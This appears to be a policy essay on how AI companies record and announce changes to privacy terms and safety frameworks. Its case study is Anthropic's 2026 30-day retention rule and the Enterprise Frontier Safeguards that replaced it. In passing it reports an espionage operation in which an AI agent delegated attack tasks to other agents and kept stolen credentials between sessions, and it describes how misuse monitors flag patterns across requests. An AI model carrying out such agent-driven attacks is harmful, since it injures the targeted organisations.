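> We publish a list of the safeguards that can read, keep, block or change what you send or receive, with the subjects each one applies to and how often it acts. In an emergency we may add a new safeguard to the list up to 15 days after we start using it. If a safeguard blocks your request, switches you to another model or limits an answer, we tell you at once and explain how to appeal. We never secretly weaken an answer. If one of our staff reads your chats because of a suspected threat, we may wait 30 days before telling you, so that we don't endanger anyone or spoil an investigation. A manager outside the safety team must approve any longer delay, and each year we publish how many people we told late. We do not publish the signals our software looks for. When we leave something out of a public document, we describe what kind of information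 it is and whether we are protecting public safety, our security or a trade secret. An outside auditor sees the full version and checks our reasons every year.

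## Recording later edits and reversals

A public rule like that is accurate when the company publishes it, but within a few months the company may have added two safeguards and hired contractors to review chats. Anyone still relying on the original text will then be wrong about who can read their messages.

A notice can also go out of date while its wording stays the same. For example, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for businesses applies to more prompts each time the company adds a model to its Covered Models list, which grew from two models in June 2026 to six by November. Anthropic dates each addition, so customers can at least work out when the rule began to apply to each model.

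A silent edit is a change to a published policy that the company doesn't announce or log. People who read a help page in June have little reason to read it again in July, so they will go on believing what the company told them after the company has made it untrue.

### What a change log needs

A change log is a dated public list of edits. It costs little to keep, because the company already has both versions of the text. Each entry needs five parts, as in this invented example:

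| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | We edited the text on 4 May. Contractors start on 1 June. |
| Old text | "Our employees read chats that our software flags." |
| New text | "Our employees and contractors read chats that our software flags." |
| Reason | Flagged chats have doubled since January, and we have too few staff to review them. |
| Direction | Less private: more people can read your chats. |

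The entry gives one date for the change to the text and another for the change in practice, because companies often make them at different times. It quotes the old sentence in full, so readers don't have to trust the company's summary of it.

The reason given for an edit should make clear whether the company changed what it does or only corrected its description. Anthropic drew this distinction for consumers in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a page of dated summaries that describes some of the December 2024 edits as clarifications that did not "stem from any changes to our data processing activities".

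For each edit, a company should state whether the change strengthens or weakens its promise from the user's point of view, since one revision can strengthen one promise and weaken another. Companies will be most tempted to leave out this detail.

A log doesn't replace a separate notice of an important change, but it also records the edits that seemed too small to announce.

### How often companies leave changes out

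The closest measurement of silent edits concerns safety frameworks, in which AI developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. He also collected each company's own account of its changes, such as a change log or an announcement.

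Seven of the twelve companies had revised their frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. For twelve of their revisions, Zhu listed the commitments in the old version, looked for each one in the new version, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. He counted commitments that appeared only in the new version as additions.

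A change was material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company had to disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "must" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section was not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, it counted as weakened.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. He sorted the answers into three groups:

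- **Announced.** Meta wrote in its change log that its rule for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This weakened the rule, and readers could see that.
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It described this in its log as "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't tell readers which way the cadence moved.
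- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. Only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation survived the revision, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this.

Zhu calculated a strict rate of silent changes, which includes partially announced changes, and a lenient rate, which does not. OpenAI's revision, for example, had 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and left 10 unannounced. Its strict rate is therefore 24 in 42, or 57 per cent, and its lenient rate is 10 in 42, or 24 per cent.

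The table gives the results for the eight revisions that came with an account. The other four were by xAI, which published none.

| Type of change | Number | Silent, strict rate | Silent, lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments. (The rows of his main table add up to 307, but the percentages are the same.) Of these, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, so those 230 changes made up just under half of all material changes. The 75 per cent figure covers only changes to existing commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

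The companies weakened commitments silently more often than they strengthened them silently by the strict rate, but the difference almost disappears by the lenient rate. They mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but when they weakened a commitment they were less likely to make clear what had changed or that the new version was weaker. A log that marks each edit as a strengthening or a weakening would fix this.

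Longer accounts did not help much. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict rate. Companies that listed more separate items tended to do better, although eight revisions are too few to be sure.

A redline is a copy of a document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its framework, but not for the largest, in February 2026. Zhu traced one of these five revisions in full, and only the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries left out one change and mentioned another without giving its direction. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whom they favour.

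Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta narrowed the scope of its framework this way. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceeded them.

A log is also hard to check if the company removes the old versions. Anthropic keeps an itemised log for a companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but withdrew the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them. Readers can see the changes Anthropic reports but cannot compare the texts.

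### How far to trust the figures

The line between "announced" and "partially announced" is hard to draw. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually. He then re-examined every row where repeat runs had disagreed with his codes. The lenient rate fell from 53 per cent before this re-examination to 30 per cent at the end, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so the strict rate is more dependable.

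Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand. The second coders were two more Claude models, and on a sample, their agreement with him about announcements fell below the usual standard for this kind of research. Anthropic makes Claude and also has the most versions in the study of any developer. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a check by other people or by another company's models would be useful.

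The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is also based on few cases. It appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but OpenAI's had only two strengthened commitments and Anthropic's February revision only four. Zhu's statistical test treats each change as independent, although one team probably wrote all the changes in a revision together. He warns about this problem when comparing types of account, and it applies here too.

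Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. The people who write change logs may be more eager to describe new work than to list what it replaced. The new text was also public in every case, so a careful reader with both versions could have found each change.

### Small edits to privacy policies

Zhu's figures don't apply directly to privacy terms. Tao and colleagues studied those, but they measured what AI providers edited, not whether the providers announced the edits. Their software matched each sentence in a new policy with the most similar sentence in the previous version. If the two were more than half alike, it counted a modification. Otherwise, it counted a deletion and an addition. The software found 3,463 edits up to August 2025, which two of the researchers sorted by subject. Most were additions, and the most heavily edited subject was the data that companies collect from their own users.

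Some of the most revealing edits were small. OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and later restored the word. Mistral, a French developer, wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data, then changed this to "good practices". It also deleted a sentence about making commercially reasonable efforts to remove identifying details before training. Other edits favoured users. For example, OpenAI added "only" to a sentence about when it stores personal information.

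Few of these edits would justify an email to millions of people. But a user who wants to know whether OpenAI always aggregates data, or only sometimes, needs to know which version is current and when it changed. A log can record such edits without sending everyone a notice.

Providers also moved text out of their main policies. Mistral moved its information on outside service providers to a separate site and its definitions to a data processing agreement. Zhu found a similar pattern in safety frameworks, where companies left six of eight relocated commitments out of their own accounts of the changes. A log that covers only the main policy will at best record such a move as a deletion, and will miss every later edit to the moved text. The log should also cover help pages and addenda.

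Tao and colleagues relied on copies in the Internet Archive, so they would have missed any edit that a company made and undid between two captures.

### Three versions of one help page

Anthropic's help page on its 30-day retention rule, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), gave different assurances in July than in June, and Anthropic had edited it again by October. The June text, published under an earlier title, survives in a copy that a Hacker News mirror site made on 9 June, no more than 15 minutes after Anthropic updated the page. A second copy has the same wording.

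The table compares the main assurances in June and July:

| Subject | June | July | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff may read chats | Only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request | Only through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" | Worse: the threshold is lower and the list of grounds is open-ended |
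| Who is kept out | "Employees" | "Personnel" | Better, if "personnel" includes contractors |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned | Worse: the assurance is gone |
| What escapes deletion after 30 days | Data that is part of a safety investigation, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Data that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Worse: a flag is probably more common than an investigation |
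| Record of access | A tamper-proof log | The same | None |

The addition of "for example" may matter more than the loss of "serious", though it is harder to spot. In June, Anthropic gave two grounds for reading a customer's chats and ruled out all others. In July, it gave one ground as an example, so customers can't tell what the others are. Anthropic also dropped the customer's written request from the text. That may no longer be a ground, or Anthropic may just have stopped listing it.

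The wider exception to deletion could also have a large effect, because Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. In July, the company still described the exceptions as "rare cases" but gave no figure.

The October version kept the July assurances word for word. It dropped two references to a technical white paper on Anthropic's privacy controls, which left customers with less to check. It also added that some organisations could use Anthropic's Fable models with zero data retention, a clear improvement for them. By July, Anthropic had already removed June's endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, which did not affect anyone's rights.

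Neither later version mentions these changes. In both, the policy "goes into effect on June 9, 2026", so a customer who first reads the page in October could take it for the original. Anthropic's dated summaries don't record the changes either, because they cover consumer accounts and this rule affects businesses. Anthropic may have written to the affected customers privately.

Readers can't tell from the edits why Anthropic made them or whether its practice changed. Reviewers' tools may still block copying. An automated flag may always have been enough to extend retention, in which case the July text corrected a mistake in the June one. Either way, the customers who had switched on retention in June needed to know, because they had either agreed to a rule that Anthropic then changed or relied on a description that was wrong from the start.

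Anthropic could have settled the question with one log entry. If the July wording was a correction, for instance, it could have written: "We have corrected our description of when we keep data beyond 30 days. Since 9 June, an automated flag has been enough for us to do so, but our original text wrongly mentioned only investigations."

Edits can also make a company's pages inconsistent with one another. In November, Anthropic's Covered Models page still used the June wording, "safety investigation", to describe the exception. A company that logs edits to all its documents in one place is more likely to notice when it has updated only one of them.

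### What the law requires

California's rule about recording changes applies to safety frameworks. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 added, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same rule, including the 30-day limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

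The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a change log to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. They must send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. That deadline is shorter than California's, but the update goes to a regulator and the public may not see it.

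Zhu argues that none of this is enough, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. A developer could satisfy the rule by writing "We have made our safeguards more flexible" and leave readers to find thirty weakened commitments. He proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

His figures give no sign that the California rule has reduced silence so far. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent for the five published afterwards. These are too few revisions to rule out an effect.

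SB 53 would not require a developer that tripled its data retention period to publish a justification unless the change also modified its safety framework. The GDPR and the FTC Act may require the developer to tell people about the change, but neither specifically requires it to show the old text beside the new. A developer can do this voluntarily in a change log, and since an entry takes minutes to write, it can publish one on the day it edits the page.

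### Outside trackers

When a company keeps no log, outsiders can sometimes make one. Open Terms Archive, a free and open-source project, automatically downloads companies' terms several times a day, records any differences and publishes every version. Its current collection on generative AI, started on 11 November 2025, checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. An earlier collection, described in Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025.

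Researchers and users both draw on these archives. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech*, used one to follow policy updates during 2025 and concluded that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training. When Anthropic introduced its training setting that year, commenters on Hacker News argued over whether it was opt-in or opt-out. One quoted the terms and linked to an archived copy to show that it was opt-out.

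Other trackers try to assess the changes as well as record them. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) is an automated assessment of the Anthropic consumer privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas counted 23 added sentences, 9 removed and 63 modified, and labelled the overall direction negative for users.

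Anthropic summarised the same revision under four headings. It wrote that it might ask users to confirm their age or identity to keep its services safe, and that the policy described the information involved. ConductAtlas reported that this information includes biometric data, such as data from a face scan. By Zhu's standard the change looks partially announced, because the summary identifies the subject but leaves out the fact most likely to worry people. A model generated ConductAtlas's assessment and no person had read it, so anyone relying on it should check the policy itself. Anthropic links to all previous versions.

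Open Terms Archive follows fewer than five documents per AI service on average, far fewer than the number of privacy-related help articles Anthropic alone publishes, so a document like the retention page could go untracked. Trackers also record only text, so only the company can explain why it made an edit and whether its practice changed too.

### Announcing a reversal

Sometimes a company has to withdraw a change altogether, perhaps because customers objected or the new rule didn't work. People who were subject to that rule need to know what was wrong with it, whom it affected, and what will happen to the data the company collected while it was in force, even if the company would rather present the withdrawal as good news and move on.

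Anthropic admitted that hiding Fable 5's safeguard had been a mistake. When a safeguard weakens answers, the people affected also need to know which answers to check.

When a company changes a retention rule, it is easier to overlook the data it has already collected. When Anthropic relaxed its rule, it explained on the Covered Models page which organisations could apply for an exemption, that the arrangement was temporary, and that automated checks would still run on every request. It did not explain there what would happen to prompts it had already kept from those organisations. Most would expire within 30 days anyway, but flagged ones could last much longer. Higher up the page, it also left a sentence saying that zero data retention "is not available" with these models, so someone who stopped reading there would not learn that the rule had been relaxed.

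Suppose a chatbot company extended its retention period from 30 to 90 days on 1 March and found six months later that it had gained very little. It could write:

> **From today, we are going back to keeping new chats for 30 days.** On 1 March we extended the period to 90 days because we expected the longer record to help us catch people who spread attacks over several weeks. We were wrong about how much it would help. It led us to 14 attackers, and we could have caught 13 of them without it. The change affected everyone who used the service after 1 March. Our reviewers also read 212 conversations that we would otherwise have deleted, and we are writing to the people concerned. By 15 September we will delete all older chats, including copies, except 40 that are part of open investigations. We used some flagged chats to train our misuse detector and can't remove them from it, so we will replace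 the detector by 1 December.

The company admits that its prediction was wrong, which is more useful than "we have listened to your feedback" because readers can compare the admission with the reason the company gave in March. The company also mentions the one attacker it would have missed with a shorter period. Some users may think that catching one attacker justified the longer period, and they can argue this only if they know the figure.

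The last paragraph is the hardest to write because chats leave traces elsewhere. The company has to look for training data, safety summaries, case files and accounts it closed because of something in an old chat. It cannot take back a conversation it passed to the police, and it should say so in its message to that user unless this would endanger someone or harm an investigation.

A reversal can also take away a protection. If Anthropic ends its temporary zero-retention arrangement, the organisations using it will need to know the date well in advance, as they would for any new retention rule. They will also need confirmation that the new retention rule applies only to prompts sent after that date.

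The company should keep the original notice online, add a dated line at the top linking to the reversal, and give the reversal its own log entry. People who closed their accounts over the original change won't see a message in the app, and the company may have rightly deleted their email addresses, so they are most likely to learn of the reversal from the original notice.

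## Criteria for an honest notice, tried on one case

Anyone judging a notice of a safety-driven change can check it against ten criteria:

1. The company states in the first line that this is a change, and whether it makes users' data more private or less.
2. The old rule and the new one stand side by side.
3. The company names the people and products that the change affects, and those it doesn't.
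4. The company states what leads a person to read someone's content, and who outside the company may receive it.
5. The company gives every purpose of the change, including its own benefit, and names the uses it rules out.
6. The notice includes the start date and explains what happens to data collected earlier.
7. Users have a real choice, or the company tells them that they have none.
8. If the company is withholding something, it admits this.
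9. The company logs later edits.
10. An outsider can check the most important claims.

A judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and quotes the words that decided it, so that anyone who disagrees can see the reason for the mark. Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 is a good test case because the company gave a serious reason for the rule and published it openly, yet customers objected so strongly that it changed course within three months.

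### The rule of 9 June

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and outputs of both models for 30 days. Until then, a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could generally expect Anthropic not to store its content. In its article on these agreements, though, Anthropic reserves the right to store what it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. The new rule ruled out ZDR for the two models on every platform that offered them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would also cover any later model that Anthropic judged similarly capable.

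Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In its help article on the rule, it mentioned repeated jailbreak attempts, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. It treated Fable 5 like Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, because the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards.

Both leading companies have since given examples of such attacks. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told Axios about a simpler pattern, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about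 remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

Anthropic published the rule in its launch post, in the help article and on its Covered Models page, but worded the retention period differently in each. In the help article, Anthropic said it would keep prompts and outputs "for 30 days" and then delete them except in rare cases. On the Covered Models page, it called this a "30-day minimum". In the launch post, it promised deletion after 30 days "in almost all cases".

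The help article described the main protections. Anthropic limited and logged its employees' access to conversations, and eligible customers could add their own encryption keys. In the launch post, Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety.

### How customers reacted

Microsoft sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, but the day after the launch it reportedly told its own employees not to use the model for work. The source, Mentat's blog post *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), also wrongly claimed that Anthropic had not advertised the retention rule in its announcement, so the story about Microsoft needs better confirmation. Even if it is true, Microsoft may have had reasons other than the retention rule, since the same release included the hidden safeguard on AI research.

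The evidence about regulated firms is better. CX Today reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the legal obstacle, since the GDPR lets a supplier store personal data for a company under a suitable contract. Anthropic later gave a more convincing explanation in its 1 September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A firm that adds a supplier with access to its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and arrange secure storage and audits. Some firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Someone at Anthropic reading a flagged conversation could break those rules even if the storage was secure.

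Analysts at Forrester emphasised that a company that had negotiated a zero-retention agreement would lose it for any traffic it sent to these models, and had no way to opt out.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It kept the rule anyway because it considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. This is some evidence that the safety reason was sincere, since a company rarely adopts a rule that it expects will drive customers away unless it has another reason to, but it is not proof, because Anthropic wrote the report itself.

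### Where the data went next

Anthropic's competitors did not follow. On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to customers' content. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. The table compares the June rule with the two alternatives.

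| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds prompts and outputs | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon's and Google's platforms | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form with keys the customer controls | The customer, in its own cloud storage |
| What a flag produces | A possible review by Anthropic's staff | A full alert for the customer, and a category and severity for OpenAI | A case file for the customer, without prompts or outputs |
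| Who reads flagged content | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Who can use it | Anyone using a covered model, by default | Business customers whom OpenAI approves | Organisations that Anthropic finds eligible |
| Progress by early December 2026 | In force for six models | A documented option | Public beta, with Microsoft's platform still to come |

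Both alternatives still store the data somewhere. They differ most in who decides what to do about a flag. OpenAI uses the signal it receives to decide whether to act against the customer, who can investigate using its own records and appeal. Under EFS, Anthropic sends the flag to the customer, whose "people take it from there". That works well when a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, because the bank wants to know, but less well when the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic presumably relies on its eligibility checks to exclude such customers, but it did not say in the announcement what it learns about a flag or what it does if a customer ignores one.

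OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By late November, OpenAI listed the new option in its developer documentation and referred readers to the white paper. Customers need approval and have to set up their own storage. OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ordinary ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing in advance. It can then do one of two things:

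- It can keep the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems, closed to human reviewers unless the law requires a review.
- If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

OpenAI mentioned neither arrangement in its August post, where it wrote that its staff do not get access to customer content "even when it is flagged". OpenAI customers therefore face no general rule like Anthropic's, but a customer that receives a letter could be in much the same position.

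Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in November. Pogorelec reported that it was available on Anthropic's own platform, on the Amazon version of that platform, and on Amazon's and Google's AI services. In some of these deployments, the cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, runs the safety software. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR.

Everyone else is still under the June rule. In early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed six models that require 30 days' retention: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. An organisation can avoid the requirement only by qualifying for EFS or getting Anthropic's express authorisation. It can apply for EFS through a form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, but Anthropic warns there that completing the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic designed EFS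 with large banks and companies, so a small law firm that doesn't qualify may well be in the same position as in June.

### Scoring the June notice

The scores below are for the help article as Anthropic published it on 9 June, because it was the fullest account of the rule. A criterion is scored "partly met" at most if the relevant facts appeared only in the launch post or on the Covered Models page.

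| Criterion | Score | Deciding words | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First line | Partly met | "we are requiring limited data retention and review" | Readers learn of a requirement but not that ZDR ends |
| 2. Old and new rules | Not met | "retained for 30 days" | Only the new rule appears |
| 3. Who is affected | Met | "This change only applies to organizations" | A list of the affected ZDR customers follows, and Anthropic tells consumers they are unaffected |
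| 4. Review and recipients | Partly met | "flagged for potential serious harm or upon a customer's written request" | The triggers are clear, but outside recipients are missing |
| 5. Purposes | Partly met | "for trust and safety purposes" | The promise not to train is only in the launch post |
| 6. Dates and earlier data | Met | "goes into effect on June 9, 2026" | The models were new, so there was no earlier data |
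| 7. Choice | Met | "For all other models, everything you use is unaffected" | Customers could refuse and keep their old terms |
| 8. Withheld facts | Not met | None | Anthropic neither defines "potential serious harm" nor admits that it is withholding the definition |
| 9. Later edits | Not met | None | Anthropic had changed several assurances by July without logging them |
| 10. Outside checks | Partly met | "Eligible organizations also have the option" | Some customers can get their own record of access, but others must trust Anthropic's |

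The notice met three criteria, partly met four and failed three. Counting each partial as half a point, it scores five out of ten. The total is a rough guide at best, because the criteria don't matter equally. A notice that left out an important purpose would have the same defect as Twitter's security prompts, however well it did on the other nine criteria.

The first criterion was the hardest to score. "Requiring" is a strong word, and the 30-day figure comes in the next sentence. But "limited data retention" could also describe a company limiting how much data it keeps, the opposite of what these customers were about to experience. An administrator who knew the old terms would have understood the phrase, but one who had taken over the account a month earlier might not have.

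Anthropic could easily have met the second criterion. The article mentioned customers with ZDR several times but didn't tell them that they couldn't have it with these models. Anthropic put the most useful information for those customers on the Covered Models page, where it wrote that ZDR "is not available" and that they could keep using earlier models under their existing settings.

The score for purposes depends partly on whether Anthropic uses the 30-day record to catch competitors distilling its models, which the notice left unclear. Anthropic tries to stop such distillation, and the record would help because distillers send a great many requests. Catching them protects Anthropic's business as well as public safety, so if the company uses the record this way, "trust and safety purposes" is true but incomplete. If it doesn't, it could have said so in one sentence.

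Anthropic could have fixed several of these problems in its opening paragraph. This version assumes that the company's usual two-year limit for flagged content applied:

> **Zero data retention (ZDR) is not available with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.** Under your ZDR agreement, we normally store none of your prompts or outputs. From 9 June, if you use either of these models, we will store your prompts and outputs for 30 days to detect attacks that span many requests. Our staff may read conversations that our software flags for potential serious harm, and we may keep those conversations for up to two years. We do not publish what sets off a flag, because attackers could use it. Your ZDR agreement still applies to our other models.

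The new version is 81 words without the heading. It would raise the first, second and eighth criteria to "met", and it contains nothing that Anthropic was trying to hide. It still doesn't name the outside recipients, because only Anthropic knows who they are.

### Objections to the notice and objections to the rule

Some complaints about the June change are about the notice, and others are about the rule itself. Only complaints that the company could answer by rewriting the notice are a reason to mark the notice down. To answer the others, the company would have to defend the rule or change it.

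An objection of the first kind came from the Hacker News user pseudosavant, commenting on lebovic's link to the notice, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Pseudosavant complained that the real period was "at least 30 days" and that the launch post relied heavily on the word "almost", and concluded that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wanted. The Covered Models page confirms that 30 days is a minimum, but the conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic limited longer retention to safety investigations and legal duties. However, the notice gave no maximum period and no estimate of how often Anthropic kept data longer, so readers had little information to correct that impression.

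Mentat's complaint that Anthropic had buried the rule is also about the notice, but it is factually wrong. The Decoder reported the rule when it covered the launch, so a journalist reading Anthropic's materials for the first time had no trouble finding it.

Regulated firms objected to the rule itself. A hospital with a duty to keep outsiders away from its records would have had the same problem even if Anthropic's notice had been perfect, and a clearer notice would have produced the same objection sooner. Forrester's point about contracts is also mostly about the rule, although a notice stating "this overrides your agreement" would have saved customers' lawyers some work.

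Stripe could consistently approve of how Anthropic had explained the June rule and still want a different one. In June its security chief praised Anthropic in the help article for "providing transparency into data handling and retention". In September Stripe endorsed EFS, saying it would let the company use these models while keeping the logs in its own Amazon account. Anthropic chose both endorsements, so they are weak evidence of what customers thought in general.

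The strongest objection to the rule is that Anthropic may not have needed to hold the data itself. Anthropic wrote in June that detecting these attacks "requires temporarily retaining prompts and outputs". That may be true, and EFS retains them too, but within three months both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems in which the customer holds them. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it needed a safeguard on launch day and that the better system took months to build. But if it was already working on an alternative in June, it could have told customers so, and some of them would not have had to decide whether to leave.

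The interim arrangement is harder to defend. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that it "is not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data, yet it gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, which meant relying on that kind of analysis for them. It also reported that some attackers had stolen enterprise customers' credentials, so a customer's good reputation doesn't remove the risk. Perhaps Anthropic judged the danger acceptable for a few months with customers it knew well. If so, the June rule was less essential for those customers than Anthropic had claimed, and to be honest with users it should have acknowledged in the announcement that it was accepting some risk to keep those customers.

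### Scoring the September announcement

The September announcement scores four out of ten, slightly lower than the June notice, even though the change was good news for the customers it covered and good news is usually easy to announce honestly. It met one criterion, partly met six, which count for half a point each, and failed three.

The notice clearly met the seventh criterion, on choice. Storage in the customer's own cloud, customer-controlled keys and fully automated review are each optional, and Anthropic wrote that customers enable "the ones your organization needs".

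The notice failed the third criterion because Anthropic offered the new system to "eligible customers" without explaining who was eligible or mentioning that everyone else would stay under the June rule. On the sixth, Anthropic said the system would start "later this fall" but did not say what would happen to prompts it had kept since June. On the eighth, it listed some of the misuse its software looks for, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, but did not say that it was withholding the details.

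The other six were partly met:

- On the first line, Anthropic announced a system offering both ZDR's privacy and "state-of-the-art safeguards for detecting misuse". Readers could tell that something had improved, but the 30-day rule it was relaxing came up only in the seventh paragraph.
- The old and new rules both appear, several paragraphs apart.
- Flags go to the customer, and "no human review by Anthropic employees is required". But because fully automated review is optional, a customer who sets up only its own storage might still have Anthropic's staff reading flagged content.
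- Anthropic ruled out training on business data without explicit permission, and admitted that customers had found the old rule difficult. It did not mention the risk to its own revenue, which it had described in the August report.
- Anthropic recorded the reversal by describing the June rule in the new post, but later added the exemption to the help article without logging the edit.
- Customers can check who opened their stored data because they control the keys and the audit logs. They can't check what the safety software does with the text once it has unlocked it.

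The last of these got the same score in June, although customers can now check much more. Three grades are too few to show an improvement of that size, so a judge should always quote the words that decided the score alongside it.

Anthropic framed the change favourably in its announcement and elsewhere. It promised "the best of both worlds", and when it launched Fable 5.1 it said EFS gave customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", according to CX Today. Under the old ZDR, nobody stored the content. Under EFS, the customer stores it so that Anthropic's software, or a cloud provider's, can analyse it, which brings back the risks of theft and court orders. Anthropic now calls the old arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR", and its documentation explains that "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. A hospital that has told patients nobody keeps their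 chats would need to read that definition carefully, because under EFS the hospital keeps them.

Anthropic's announcement also included more than a dozen customer endorsements. In one, the software company Cognition wrote that customer data "never leave our side". That can't be literally true, because a model running on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's machines has to receive a prompt to answer it. Cognition probably meant that the data is not stored elsewhere. But a company that publishes an endorsement in its own notice is vouching for it, and should correct or drop one that claims too much.

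Anthropic's statement in the announcement that the new options do not "change model behavior, API pricing, or rate limits" also became misleading later. It was accurate as far as it went, and Anthropic was open about the storage charges that customers would pay their cloud provider. But according to *API and data retention*, customers who use EFS can't submit new batch processing jobs or use Anthropic's service for running agents. If they use their own encryption keys, they also can't make the covered models return answers in a fixed data format. Anthropic may not have known this in September. Since engineers will discover a missing feature within days, the chance of exposure is close to 100 per cent, and by the break-even calculation Anthropic could not benefit from this kind of framing.

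The trade press reported the change as more favourable than it was. CX Today reported in its headline that Anthropic was dropping the retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1, although the requirement still applies to both by default. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the new terms "the big win for customers". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* had a more careful headline. The Stack gave the most accurate summary, which was that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor but can keep it in their own cloud under their own retention rules. That summary would have opened the announcement better than the sentence Anthropic used.

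### Where two judges could differ

Two careful people scoring the June notice would probably agree on the start date and the missing log, but they could reasonably disagree on at least four other things. Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

The first is which documents count as the notice. A judge who included the launch post and the Covered Models page would raise the second criterion to "partly met" and might raise the fifth as well. The judges should settle this before they start. A workable rule is to score the document the company directs affected people to, along with any screen they have to pass through, and to give partial credit for facts published elsewhere at the same time.

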